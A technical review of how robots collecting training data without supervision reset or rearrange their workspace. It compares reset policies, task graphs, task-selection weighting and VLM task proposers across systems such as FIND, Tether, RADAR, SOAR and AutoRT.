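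Undoing the steps in the correct order does not guarantee a correct reset, because each reverse step undoes only the intended effect of a forward step. If the robot put the bowl on the shelf and then the cloth, the reverse plan would correctly take down the cloth first. But if the cloth had pushed the bowl out of reach, the reset would fail at its second step, because the push was not in the forward plan and the reverse plan has no step to undo it.

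A state machine decides what happens after each attempt:

| Forward task | Reverse task | What the computer saves | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Both recordings | Repeats the same task without a new plan |
| Succeeds | Fails | The forward recording only | Photographs the changed scene and plans a new task |
| Fails | Does not run | Neither recording | Photographs the scene and plans a new task |

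A failed reset does not waste the successful attempt before it, and the VLM can plan around whatever the robot left behind. But the state machine has no state for asking a person to help. It treats every scene as a possible starting point, even when only trivial tasks remain.

The state machine also depends on the judging step. After a reverse task, a VLM answers a question about the final image, such as whether the cube is on the table or in the box. A cube at the edge of the table would pass this check just as one in its original place would, so small errors could accumulate over many resets judged successful. A false success is worse, because the system then repeats its old plan in a scene that no longer suits it. AutoEval's learned reset policy had the same problem in the eggplant trials.

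*RADAR* reports success rates of 70 to 100% on seven basic tasks in simulation, and of 80%, 40% and 90% on three longer ones. The researchers restored the scene from the simulator's record after each of the ten trials per task, so these figures do not measure resetting. One longer task, in which the robot closes a box and then opens it, comes closest to testing undoing, and it succeeded nine times out of ten. On a real arm, *RADAR* shows examples such as folding a towel and picking out a strawberry from among other objects, but gives no success rates. It presents the system as a way to remove people from data collection, but acknowledges that fully reliable resetting remains an open problem.

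### How failures add up within a pair

A complete cycle requires the forward policy and the restoring policy to succeed one after the other. *RADAR* gives the approximate probability as

$$p_{pair} \approx p_{forward} \times p_{reverse}.$$

On RoboClaw's body lotion task, the forward policy eventually succeeded in 43 of 50 trials and the inverse policy in 36 of 50, so the probability that both succeed is about $0.86 \times 0.72 = 0.62$. For the lipstick task, it is $0.46 \times 0.86$, or about 0.40. This assumes that the inverse policy works as well from the scenes the forward policy leaves as it did in its own tests. If those scenes are messier, the true probability is lower.

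With a 62% success rate per pair, the chance of ten successful lotion cycles in a row is below 1%. If every failed pair required a person, the robot would complete fewer than two cycles on average before someone had to help, and RoboClaw would be of little use overnight.

But the robot can often continue after a failed pair. After a non-degrading failure, the lotion bottle is still at the start or the goal, so the same policy can try again. If all failures were like this, the loop would continue more slowly, with about 2.6 attempts per completed cycle instead of two.

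The run ends when a degrading failure, such as a fallen bottle, leaves a scene that neither policy nor any recovery policy can handle. Let $d$ be the share of failed attempts that do this. If the robot retries after all the other failures, a policy with success rate $p$ eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

In the six-hour FIND run, roughly one in every four to seven failed attempts required a person, so $d = 0.2$ is a plausible value for illustration. For the lotion, the forward policy would then eventually succeed 97% of the time and the inverse policy 93% of the time, and the robot would complete about nine cycles on average before it needed help. If $d$ were 0.05, the average would rise to about 36 cycles. Improving the inverse policy's single-attempt success rate from 72% to 86% while $d$ stayed at 0.2 would raise the average to only about 15 cycles.

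This also helps reconcile RoboClaw's results with the warning from Mirchandani and colleagues that someone needs to monitor a reset that fails even 1% of the time. RoboClaw's inverse policies failed 14 to 28% of the time, yet the system greatly reduced interventions. The robot could presumably retry after many of those failures. The oven mitt got stuck under its hook far less often than that, but the robot could not free it by repeating the same motion.

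### Whether undoing is easier than doing

Fang and colleagues, who built FIND to work without resets, doubt that robots should try to restore scenes. They argue that putting displaced objects back after many kinds of failure can be harder than the original task, and that a robot able to restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is meant to learn.

Mirchandani and colleagues start from the requirement that a reset must be easier than the task, and they find that many complex tasks meet it. Li and colleagues designed their inverse tasks to be simpler than the forward tasks, but by the fifth round the forward policies for the lotion and the primer succeeded more often than their inverses. A restoring policy can be less reliable than the forward policy, even when its task is simpler, if the forward policy gets more training.

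Much of the disagreement about how hard a task is to undo comes from assuming different starting states. Undoing a successful task may be simple because the object is in a known place, but a failed task can leave it almost anywhere. Insertion, folding, stacking and pouring show how much this difference matters.

**Insertion** suits a restoring policy best, because pushing a nut onto a peg requires precise alignment but pulling it off does not. Mirchandani and colleagues removed the nut by replaying a recorded motion, without any learning, and did the same with a roll of tape on a hook. A failed insertion usually left the object on the table, where a simple program could pick it up and move it to a new starting position. An object that jammed halfway or rolled off the table would need a different remedy.

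The restoring policy can also have the harder half of the task. In one of the simulations by Eysenbach and colleagues, the forward policy removed a peg from a hole and the reset policy had to put it back. Early aborts kept the peg close to the hole at first, so the reset policy began with short, easy insertions. As the reset policy improved, the forward policy could move the peg further away. This progression solved the task, while a policy that practised only insertion, with the peg taken out by hand each time, never improved. Whenever the reset policy failed, the simulation could put the peg back in the hole, but a real robot would need a person to do this.

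How hard **folding** is to undo depends on which starting configurations are allowed. Mirchandani and colleagues wanted their robot to fold a sock from any configuration, so it could reset the scene by picking up the sock and flinging it onto the table. The fling worked equally well after a good fold or a bad one. If the folding policy had needed a flat sock, the robot would have had to find the edges and smooth out the creases, which could easily be harder than folding. The objection from Fang and colleagues would then apply even after a successful fold.

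**Stacking** is easier to undo after a success than after a failure. To unstack two cubes, the robot lifts the top one and puts it down almost anywhere, while stacking requires it to place one cube squarely on the other. The demonstrations that Fang and colleagues collected support this, with stacking averaging 165 recorded time steps and unstacking 127. But a failed stack can leave two cubes pressed together with no room for the gripper. Arrangements like this sometimes required a person's help in their six-hour run.

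In their demonstrations, though, removing an object was not always quicker than placing it. Hanging a mug on a rack took 179 steps on average, but taking it off took 328. The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the demonstrator may have spent extra time setting the mug down carefully.

**Pouring** suits a restoring policy worst, although none of these papers tests it. The robot can undo pouring water from a jug into a glass only by pouring it back, which also requires good aim. Any water that misses is lost from both containers and stays on the table, because the reverse motion doesn't remove it. If each pour spilled 2% of the water, about half would be gone after 17 cycles of pouring out and back, even if the judging step counted every pour as a success. Dry beans would be safer, but the robot would still have to gather the ones that missed.

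Restoring policies work best for tasks whose failures leave the object close to where it started. Fang and colleagues are right that general restoration is hard, but FIND's eight tasks are also easy to undo, because they form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Unlike RoboClaw, FIND does not have to run the second task of a pair immediately after the first. Fang and colleagues list the reliance on such pairs as a limitation, because many useful tasks do not leave the scene ready for another useful task.

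### Restoring to a familiar scene

A robot does not need to recreate the exact starting scene if its policy can work from many similar ones. *Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) uses this idea in a system called ReSET, which rearranges the scene before a task instead of undoing the previous task. If a box hides a cup, for example, the robot moves the box aside and then runs its ordinary policy for grasping the cup.

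They call the familiar arrangements anchor states. Formally, anchor states vary less than the scenes the robot might otherwise have to start from:

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_a) < \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_0).$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_a$ are the covariance matrices of the original scenes and the anchor states. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variances of all the quantities that describe a scene, such as the position of each object. Under simplifying assumptions, including a linear policy, Dai and colleagues show that the gap between a policy's performance in training and in new scenes has an upper bound proportional to

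$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Halving the spread of the starting positions divides the trace by four, so it lowers this bound as much as collecting four times as many examples. Less variation is not enough on its own, however. If the robot always put the cup in the same place behind the box, the scene would be very consistent, but the camera still could not see the cup.

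ReSET learns what a convenient scene looks like from videos of people rearranging objects. It assumes that the scene becomes easier as each video progresses, so it gives later frames lower difficulty scores. Before running the task policy, it scores the current scene. If the score is too high, one network predicts how a person would move the objects, and another turns that prediction into one of three actions: picking up and placing an object, pushing or pulling it, or rotating it. ReSET then scores the scene again and repeats these steps until the score is low enough.

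In tests on four real tasks, ReSET succeeded more often than every alternative tested. Each task had 15 starting scenes, about 80% of which differed from the training scenes. To match it, an ordinary policy needed at least 70 demonstrations per task, which took an expert an hour or more. ReSET used 20 demonstrations, along with about 10 minutes of human video for each task and 20 minutes of general robot practice.

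This approach could suit unattended collection because it does not depend on knowing what the previous task did. A bowl that has drifted to the wrong side of the table needs the same correction whether one large push or twenty small ones moved it. But Dai and colleagues tested the approach on scenes they set up individually, not on scenes the robot had created over hours of running. None of their tasks required the robot to stand up a fallen bottle or separate jammed objects. The difficulty score could also be misleading in such cases, because it comes from an object's place in a human video rather than from how often the robot succeeds.

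### A second robot as the restorer

A restoring policy usually runs on the same arm as the forward policy, so it has the same reach and weaknesses. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a separate industrial arm does the restoring. The arm supports a 56 cm tall humanoid robot with four elastic ropes attached to the humanoid's shoulders while it learns to walk on a treadmill. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls sharply on the ropes, the system registers a fall. The arm then lifts the humanoid back up, and training resumes.

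The arm can lift the fallen humanoid without having to learn how, so the humanoid does not need to be good at getting up. Lifting works after many kinds of falls, so the reset does not become harder as the failures become more varied. With this help, the humanoid doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of training on the real treadmill.

The arm's job is much simpler because it restores the robot that is learning rather than a set of objects. The humanoid stays attached to the ropes, so the arm never has to find it or work out how to grasp it. Mirchandani and colleagues similarly tied their oven mitt to the robot with a string so that the robot could pull it back after a failure. On a crowded table, strings tied to every object would soon tangle. A second arm, used without strings, could reach places the first cannot and hold an object from another side, but it would need its own policy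 for recognising and grasping whatever the first arm had dropped.

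## Choosing the next task from the scene as it was left

A robot does not need to restore a scene that is already a good starting point for some other task. If it has just put a toy on a shelf, it can take the toy down, and that attempt is worth recording too. *RADAR* uses this idea only when a reset has failed. Other systems rely on it from the first episode.

The approach needs a closed task set, in which each task usually ends, even when it fails, in a scene where another can start. Such a set forms a graph, where each node is a kind of scene and each arrow is a task attempt that turns one scene into another. Failed attempts also add arrows, often to unwanted scenes.

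A run can continue as long as every scene has an arrow leading out of it. To keep all the tasks in use, the robot must also be able to get from any scene to any other by following arrows. The robot that folded a cloth all night while the bowl sat out of reach met only the first condition.

### Tasks that reset one another

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this idea in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* to keep a four-legged robot inside a practice area of 5 by 2 metres. The robot was learning to walk forwards and backwards, and before each episode the software picked whichever direction pointed towards the centre. Two of the three training runs needed no human help, and the third needed two resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier method had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run.

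This works only if each task has a counter-task that moves the robot the other way. Ha and colleagues explain that alternating the two would not be enough, because the robot may learn one direction faster than the other.

Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, applied the idea to objects. Their four-fingered robot hand, mounted on an arm, had to learn to rotate a three-pronged object in its palm. It often dropped the object, which a person would normally have put back each time. The robot learned four tasks together: moving the object to the centre of the table, picking it up, flipping it into the palm and rotating it. The software used a graph written by the designers to choose which task to practise from the current state. After a drop, the robot went back to centring the object and then moved through the later tasks again.

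The method assumes that each successful task leaves the scene in a valid starting state for the next task in the graph. The centring task handles failures, since it can start with the object in many different places. Early in training, the robot spent most of its time on centring. After about 60 hours without human intervention, it could rotate the object in about 70% of attempts. In a second experiment, the robot learned to insert a pipe into a wall fitting in about 25 hours, with a success rate above 60%.

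In simulation, Gupta and colleagues compared this network of tasks with a single pair of forward and reset policies. On the harder problems, the pair never reached the later tasks. Returning a dropped object all the way to the palm is a lot for one policy to learn, but each of the four tasks covers only a short part of the way. This partly answers Fang and colleagues' objection that restoring a scene can be harder than the original task, because no single policy has to do the whole restoration.

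Software can also learn the graph. Gupta, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration-Bootstrapped Autonomous Practicing via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, built a small kitchen with a sliding door, a cabinet door and a stove knob. Each has two positions, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible scenes. From 2.5 hours of continuous demonstrations, the software recorded which scenes people had moved between. It then chose tasks as follows:

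1. Find the shortest path from the current scene to each of the others.
2. Pick the path that would make the robot's visits to the eight scenes most even.
3. Attempt only the first task on that path, then look at the scene and plan again.

Because the robot replans after every attempt, a door left half open does not ruin the plan. Over more than 25 hours of training, with a reset about once an hour, success on sequences involving all three fixtures rose from 83% to about 95%. But the method assumes that the robot can recover from any scene. That is reasonable for doors and knobs, which cannot fall off the table, but the paper leaves the case of a fallen kettle to future work.

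### How Tether picks and reaches a task

Tether plans in much the same way, except that a VLM works out the path from a photograph. Its fixed list has six tasks: moving the toy pineapple from table to shelf and back, moving it from table to bowl and back, and moving the bowl from table to shelf and back.

The software first samples a target task, favouring tasks with few successful recordings. If task $i$ has $n_i$ successes so far, its probability of becoming the target is

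$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-n_i}}{\sum_j e^{-n_j}}.$$

This formula, a softmax over the negated counts, is sensitive to small differences between them. If five tasks have ten successes each and the sixth has seven, the sixth becomes the target 80% of the time.

The robot may not be able to start the target task immediately. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the target is to put the toy in the bowl, but the toy is already there. The VLM plans two tasks, taking the toy out and then putting it back. The robot attempts only the first, and then the whole selection, including the choice of target, starts again from the new scene. Successes per task ranged from 141 to 202, so the balance was far from exact, probably partly because tasks on the way to a target also add to the counts.

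The next table shows the graph for ordinary scenes, assuming the robot moves the toy into or out of the bowl only when the bowl is on the table, as in the example instructions, and can carry the bowl with the toy inside.

| Toy | Bowl | Tasks the robot can start |
|---|---|---|
| On the table | On the table | Toy to shelf, toy to bowl, bowl to shelf |
| On the shelf | On the table | Toy to table, bowl to shelf |
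| In the bowl | On the table | Toy to table, bowl to shelf |
| On the table | On the shelf | Toy to shelf, bowl to table |
| On the shelf | On the shelf | Toy to table, bowl to table |
| In the bowl | On the shelf | Bowl to table |

The robot can get from any of the six scenes to any other. Most failures also leave the workspace in one of these scenes. For example, if the robot drops the toy on its way to the shelf, the toy usually lands on the table.

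Liang and colleagues argue that the set is closed because the toy will always be on the table, on the shelf or in the bowl, and the bowl on the table or the shelf. This describes where the objects are but not which way up they are. If the bowl is upside down on the table, the robot can no longer do either bowl task or put the toy in the bowl. It can keep moving the toy between the table and the shelf, but none of its six tasks turns the bowl upright again. Overturned bowls accounted for four of the five interventions.

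The sampling formula would make such a trap worse. The toy would keep gaining successes on its two remaining tasks while the counts for the other four stayed the same. Once those two tasks were ten successes ahead, each blocked task would be about 22,000 times as likely to become the target as either of them. The software would then almost always target tasks the robot could not reach.

A robot can also get stuck by repeating a motion that changes nothing. Tether's policy doesn't correct itself during an attempt, so an unchanged scene could produce the same miss again. To avoid this, the software gives the policy only some of the ten demonstrations for a task. It prioritizes those that have worked well or that it has rarely tried, which varies the motion from one attempt to the next.

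### How FIND weights its tasks

FIND checks which of its eight tasks the robot can start now and samples from those, without planning a path. The tasks form four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking two cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging a mug on a rack and taking it off.

For each task $\tau_i$, FIND keeps the last 20 outcomes and calculates the recent success rate $\hat{p}_i$. The first 20 come from tests of the original policy, so the software has a reasonable estimate before practice begins. The weight of a task is

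$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\ 1 - \hat{p}_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps reliable tasks in use, partly so that the system notices if the robot gets worse at them. FIND then gives infeasible tasks a probability of zero and divides each remaining weight by the total:

$$P(\tau_i \mid z_k) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{\tau_j \in F(z_k)} w_j}.$$

Suppose the two cubes lie apart on the table, the bowl is empty, the drawer is open and the mug hangs on the rack. One task from each pair is feasible. With invented success rates and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the selection looks like this:

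| Feasible task | Recent successes | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in the bowl | 17 of 20 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Stack the cubes | 9 of 20 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Close the drawer | 20 of 20 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Take the mug off the rack | 13 of 20 | 0.35 | 32% |

Even if hanging the mug is the robot's weakest skill, with 6 successes in 20 attempts and a weight of 0.70, the probability of choosing it next is zero while the mug is on the rack. If the robot takes the mug off, hanging it becomes feasible and the probability rises to 48%.

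An easy task can therefore delay practice on a hard one. If the robot had mastered taking the mug off the rack, that task would have a weight of 0.05 and about a 6% chance of being chosen. With the other weights unchanged, the mug would stay on the rack for about 16 episodes on average before the robot could practise hanging it again. Under Tether's scheme, hanging the mug could become the target immediately, and the VLM would plan to take it off the rack first.

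FIND's weights have an advantage over Tether's when a task becomes impossible and the software doesn't detect this. However often the task fails, FIND's weight for it can't go above 1, whereas Tether's formula has no such limit. If an impossible task with a weight of 1 competed with three tasks of weight 0.3, the robot would waste about half its time on the impossible task but still have the other half for useful work.

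### What FIND's practice achieved

Fang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and trained a small network to correct its movements. A learned critic estimated whether each correction would help, and if not, the robot followed the original VLA. Before and during training, people judged 20 attempts at each of the eight tasks. The success rate, averaged over five independent runs, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final figure is based on 800 attempts, and the VLM's judgements during practice gave a similar rate of 70.4%.

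They also tested the method without its two main components. The robot improved much more slowly without the weighting towards weak tasks, and it also improved less when it applied every correction regardless of the critic's estimate. So choosing weak tasks seems to help the robot learn. It is unclear how much human help this requires, because the detailed count of interventions covers only one run of the full system. As with RoboClaw, there was no comparison with simply adding human demonstrations.

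A low success rate is only a rough guide to what a robot should practise. Kumar, Silver and colleagues (2024) note in *Practice Makes Perfect* that a robot's weakest skill may be impossible to improve, such as placing a ball on a slanted table, or irrelevant to anything people want the robot to do. Their method predicts how much one more practice attempt would improve each skill, and how much that improvement would help with the tasks people have given the robot.

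In simulation, this method took fewer attempts than practising the weakest skill, even when every skill could be improved. On a real robot with an arm, success at tidying toys into a bin rose from 53% to 93% after 120 practice steps. Like Tether, the method plans a path to the skill chosen for practice, which can take up to 19 steps. But it assumes the robot can never get permanently stuck, so a skill's tendency to wreck the scene doesn't affect the choice.

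### Practising weak skills and keeping the scene usable

The tasks most worth practising are often the most likely to leave a mess. A robot that succeeds at stacking 45% of the time has more to learn from stacking than from closing a drawer, but it will also knock the cubes together more often when stacking.

Above the minimum, FIND weights each task by its recent failure rate. If all failures were equally likely to degrade the scene, FIND would therefore choose tasks in proportion to their expected damage. In the example with the cubes and the mug, picking among the four tasks at random would give a failure rate of 26%, compared with 41% under FIND's weights. If one failure in five needed a person to intervene, the share of episodes with an intervention would rise from about 5% to 8%.

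Some failures are more damaging than others. If the robot fails to close a drawer, it can try again, but a dropped mug may roll into a pose that the policy has never seen. FIND gives both tasks the same weight if their success rates are the same. Tether's rule doesn't account for damage either. It aims for equal numbers of successes, so a task that works half the time needs about twice as many attempts as one that always works. Moving the bowl to the shelf gets its full share of attempts, even though falls from the shelf turn the bowl upside down.

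For Ha and colleagues' walking robot, the safest direction was also useful practice, so safety and learning did not conflict. On a tabletop, choosing tasks only to preserve the scene would have the robot do nothing but open and close the drawer.

Avoiding tasks the robot does poorly also has a long-term drawback. A robot that practises stacking early may jam the cubes a few times but then jam them less for the rest of the run. How much risk to take, and when, therefore depends partly on how soon a person could fix the scene. Restoring an earlier version of the policy does not help because, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, rolling back software does not repair a damaged object.

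### Putting a price on damage

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, propose choosing tasks by what the robot gains from an attempt minus what the attempt costs. They add up

$$G_n - (\lambda_t t_n + \lambda_d d_n + \lambda_h h_n)$$

over all episodes and look for the choices that make the total as large as possible. Here $G_n$ is the improvement in the robot's skill from episode $n$, $t_n$ is the time taken, $d_n$ is the distance its joints travel (a stand-in for wear) and $h_n$ is the number of interventions. The operator sets the three $\lambda$ values, which act as prices. Besides attempting a task, the robot could move the object to a better starting position or ask for help, and each of these would have its own cost.

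In one setup, a small arm had two tasks: moving a cube from a table to a tray, and retrieving it. In an early session, the arm failed twice to retrieve the cube, hovering a centimetre or two above it each time. Because each task resets the other, only one is feasible at a time, so the software would have kept repeating the retrieval at 48 seconds per attempt.

So far, Telrandhe and Sharma have tested only two simpler rules on the arm, in 51 minutes of robot time. One rule always attempted the feasible task, and the other asked for help after two failures in a row. The second rule saved no time, probably because a failure was a poor predictor of the next attempt's outcome. Immediately after failing to place the cube, the arm succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts, close to its overall rate of 28 in 47. Most failures apparently left the scene no worse, but this setup had only one cube, with nothing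 for it to jam against.

Counting interventions has a weakness as a measure of damage, because the bill can arrive late. In the example with the bowl and the cloth, the harmful task was a success, and nobody would have had to step in until much later. A rule could instead charge each task for the other tasks it is likely to put out of use. Let $R(z)$ be the set of tasks that the robot can still get back to from scene $z$, directly or through other tasks. The weight of a task would then be

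$$w'(\tau) = \max\bigl(\epsilon,\ v(\tau) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|R(z_k)| - |R(z_{k+1})|\,\bigr]\bigr).$$

Here $v(\tau)$ is the value of practising the task, such as FIND's weight or the improvement that Kumar and colleagues predict. The expected value is the average number of tasks that an attempt would make unavailable, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each task lost.

The table applies this rule to the same four tasks, with $\lambda = 1$ and invented damage rates. It assumes that jammed cubes block all four cube tasks and that a badly dropped mug blocks both mug tasks.

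| Task | FIND's weight | Failures that block tasks | Expected tasks lost | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in the bowl | 0.15 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Stack the cubes | 0.55 | 20% | 0.44 | 0.11 | 20% |
| Close the drawer | 0.05 | 0% | 0 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Take the mug off the rack | 0.35 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 50% |

Cube stacking falls from 50% of the robot's selections to 20% and is no longer its first choice. The robot practises with the mug more often instead.

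The penalty should also depend on the time. If the cubes jam at ten in the evening, the robot could lose ten hours of stacking practice, but if they jam an hour before someone arrives, it loses only one. An overnight run could therefore start with safe tasks, lower $\lambda$ as morning approaches and leave the riskiest practice until last.

The main difficulty would be estimating the damage. The six-hour FIND run had 30 interventions across eight tasks, and an average of fewer than four per task is too few to tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Designers could start with their own guesses and let the software adjust them over many runs. The software would also have to recognise when a task had become permanently impossible, which is harder than checking whether it is feasible now.

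### Drift as a source of training data

A scene that drifts from its starting arrangement can also improve the data. Tether began with ten demonstrations per task, which covered the table and shelf sparsely. During about 26 hours of play, successful attempts filled the gaps between the demonstrations and spread into new areas, such as the space around a cabinet.

Liang and colleagues trained new policies on the successful recordings after every 500 attempts. The early policies worked only when objects were in certain places, but most of the final ones succeeded almost every time with objects placed at random. On average, they did slightly better than policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. The researchers suggest this may be because people who reset a scene by hand tend to favour certain arrangements, while a long unattended run produces more varied ones. They also suggest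 that Tether's movements may be easier to learn from because they all derive from a few demonstrations and so are more alike.

Training on all the play data also raised a large pretrained VLA's success rates on three tasks from 50%, 70% and 0% to 70%, 80% and 40%, with ten trials per task.

The same variety makes the run harder to sustain. The policies trained on human demonstrations did worse than Tether's own policy on scenes that arose during play, probably because people rarely leave a bowl on its side when they demonstrate a task. The small arm that Telrandhe and Sharma built also did worse on scenes no person had set up. Its policy for placing the cube succeeded in all ten trials when a person positioned the cube, but in only 60% of attempts during unattended practice.

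Drift is therefore useful as long as the policy can handle the resulting scenes. The comparison on the drifted scenes did not include the policies trained on play data, so it is unknown whether they could have kept the run going themselves. They may have had trouble with the worst scenes, because their training data contained only successes, and a tilted bowl appeared in it only when Tether had managed to pick the bowl up.

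### Someone has to close the task set

Tether and FIND choose tasks without human help, but from lists that people wrote. Liang and colleagues picked six tasks that lead into one another even after the most common failures. Fang and colleagues built their list from pairs of tasks that undo each other. If either list included "cut the bread," the robot could do that task only until the loaf ran out.

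A task's starting state also includes the robot's pose, which a list of tasks can leave out. Telrandhe and Sharma's placing policy worked when they tested it alone, then failed five times out of five in the practice loop. The cube was in a suitable place, but the arm was not, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Returning the arm to its home position between episodes fixed the problem. A set of tasks can therefore look closed when only the objects are considered and still fail because of the arm's pose.

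A model that invents its own tasks loses this protection, because nobody can check in advance how each task will leave the scene. One possible remedy, suggested by Gupta and colleagues in their 2022 kitchen experiment, is to add a new task to the graph whenever the robot gets stuck, so that it can free itself the next time. The robot would still have to be physically able to do the new task, and Tether's single arm generally cannot turn its bowl back over.

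## What the task proposer knows about the accumulated state of the scene

A task proposer that invents its own tasks has to detect problems as they build up, but in most systems it receives only a photograph of the current scene. A photograph can show a mug lying on its side, but not that the robot has already failed three times to lift it, or that there is a toy in the closed drawer behind the mug.

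### What each proposer receives

Newer systems follow the pattern of two from 2024. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) used a language model to invent tasks for a fleet of wheeled robots in four office buildings, and collected about 77,000 episodes in seven months. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya et al., 2024) introduced SOAR, a system that recorded about 30,500 attempts by five tabletop arms in a few weeks. The table compares both with the newer systems.

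| System | Scene information for choosing a task | What it keeps from earlier episodes | How it judges an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT | A written description and a list of objects | A map of object locations, made once | No automatic success check |
| SOAR | Current image | Number of attempts at each task | Final image |
| PlayWorld | Current image | Nothing | No success check |
| FIND | Current image | Last 20 outcomes of each task | Images before and after |
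| Tether | Current image | Success counts for tasks and demonstrations | Images before and after |
| RADAR | Current image | Success statistics and the current plan | Final image |
| RoboClaw | Current image and stored notes | Subtask progress and a log of commands | Checks during and after the attempt |

FIND and Tether take a picture before each attempt, but they use it only to judge that attempt. The software picks the next task from a single current image. These systems mostly carry forward scores from earlier attempts. A score of six successes in 20 attempts shows that the robot is bad at hanging up the mug, but it doesn't show where the mug is now.

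RADAR comes closer to keeping an inventory. Before planning, its VLM lists every object in the image by name and shape, such as an oval lemon, and the plan may use only objects on that list. This stops the model from inventing objects. But the VLM makes the list from one image, so a lemon under a towel isn't on it, and nothing prompts the robot to look for it.

### SOAR and the need for resets

Zhou and colleagues wanted their VLM to invent tasks from the image, but it sometimes suggested things the arm could not do, such as opening a microwave door out of reach, so they wrote a list of tasks the robot could physically perform. The VLM marks the tasks that make sense in the current scene. If the drawer is open, for example, the VLM should rule out opening it. The software then picks the marked task the robot has tried least.

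*RADAR* criticises SOAR and similar systems for lacking a way to restore the workspace. Its claim that collection breaks down without human help once the robot has altered the scene seems too strong. SOAR chooses each task from the altered scene, and its designers put up plexiglass barriers to keep objects from falling off the table during overnight collection. *RADAR* gives no count of human interventions in SOAR, and its own system also plans a new task from whatever is on the table after a failed reset. The criticism does hold when none of the listed tasks is possible, because SOAR's proposer cannot create a task that would free the robot.

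SOAR also judges success from the final image alone, so "open the drawer" is marked successful even if the drawer was open all along. If the VLM chose that task because it mistook the open drawer for a closed one, the success label masks its mistake.

### AutoRT and the trouble with judging tasks one at a time

AutoRT adds a filter between inventing a task and attempting it:

1. The robot drives to a place with objects, where a VLM describes the scene and lists five objects in it.
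2. A language model receives this text and a set of written rules, and proposes several tasks.
3. A further query to a language model goes through the proposals. It assigns each one to a human operator, a simple picking program or a learned policy, or else rejects it and gives a reason.
4. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random.

The rules forbid injuring people, touching living things, and handling sharp or electrical objects. They also exclude objects heavier than a book and tasks that need two arms.

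The prompts that Ahn and colleagues publish have no place for earlier tasks or their results. The filter's prompt contains the rules, the robot's abilities, some worked examples and the proposed tasks, but not the scene, so the model has to judge each task by its wording.

The kinds of task allowed for the learned policy include "move x near y" and "knock down x". On a desk with a cup of water and some papers next to a laptop, the robot might move the cup near the papers and later knock it down. The filter could approve both tasks, since a cup is not sharp, electrical or heavy, but together they would spill water over the laptop. A rule against knocking down cups would prevent this, but it would also forbid knocking down an empty plastic cup on a bare table, which is harmless.

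Giving the filter a current image would help in this case because the image would show the cup next to the laptop, but it would not help when different histories lead to the same image. For example, an intact glass and one with a hairline crack from an earlier fall can look the same in the image $o_k$. A filter $A(o_k, \tau)$ that receives only the image and the proposed task $\tau$ must then return the same output for "put the glass in the bowl" in both cases, though only the intact glass is safe to squeeze.

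Small changes can also add up, even if a filter checks every task. Suppose a jar stands 12 cm from the edge of a table, and the filter accepts any task that is expected to move it by no more than 3 cm. Four accepted tasks can bring the jar to the edge. To prevent this, the filter needs either a fixed boundary that the jar must not cross or a record of where the jar started.

Ahn and colleagues tested their filter on 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes. People judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible, and the filter rejected 17 of these, or 55%. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The 14 bad tasks it missed were all meant for human operators, and the prompt for those tasks asked for complex and creative movements. The operators refused to do them, but an unattended robot has no operator who can refuse a bad task.

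The written rules worked better against the hazards they name. In scenes with items such as scissors and lifelike toy animals, the researchers prompted the model to suggest unsafe tasks, and only 27% of its suggestions were safe. When they filtered the suggestions with the full rules, 87% of the remaining tasks were safe. A filter can apply a rule about scissors from the word "scissors" alone, but it needs the cup's location to apply a rule about a badly placed cup.

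AutoRT relied on people, rather than its task proposer, to keep scenes usable for long. One person watched three to five mobile robots and occasionally reset the surroundings by hand. Staff also scattered toys, cans and other objects around the rooms and swapped them every day. The robots were guided to promising spots by a map of object locations, which was surveyed once and reused for all later episodes.

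AutoRT's prompt has a slot for a general instruction from a person, such as "how would you clean this mess?" In a test with 75 tasks, such instructions raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%, while the share of feasible ones fell from 83% to 77%. The slot could also be useful for maintenance if software filled it whenever a scene needed tidying, but AutoRT has no step that detects this.

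### PlayWorld puts tidying first

PlayWorld's proposer does have such a step. Yin and colleagues mark out a square on the table with tape and tell the VLM to check first whether any object is outside it. If so, the VLM must output an instruction to move that object towards the centre of the table. Only if everything is inside may it invent a task:

$$
\tau_k =
\begin{cases}
\text{move object } x \text{ towards the centre} & \text{if } x \text{ is outside the tape,} \\
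\text{an invented task} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Maintenance therefore has strict priority over novelty. A new task, however interesting, has to wait until the carrot is back inside the square. This rule is simpler than weighing the value of practice against the risk of damage, and it requires no estimate of either.

The rule also works without memory, because a displaced object stays in view until someone moves it. Suppose the VLM overlooks an object outside the tape 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of overlooking the same object three times in a row is 0.1%. The mistakes would probably be related, since the same shadow or camera angle could cause all three, but each look still gives the system another chance to notice the object. Yin and colleagues say the approach works well, though they give no error rate for the check.

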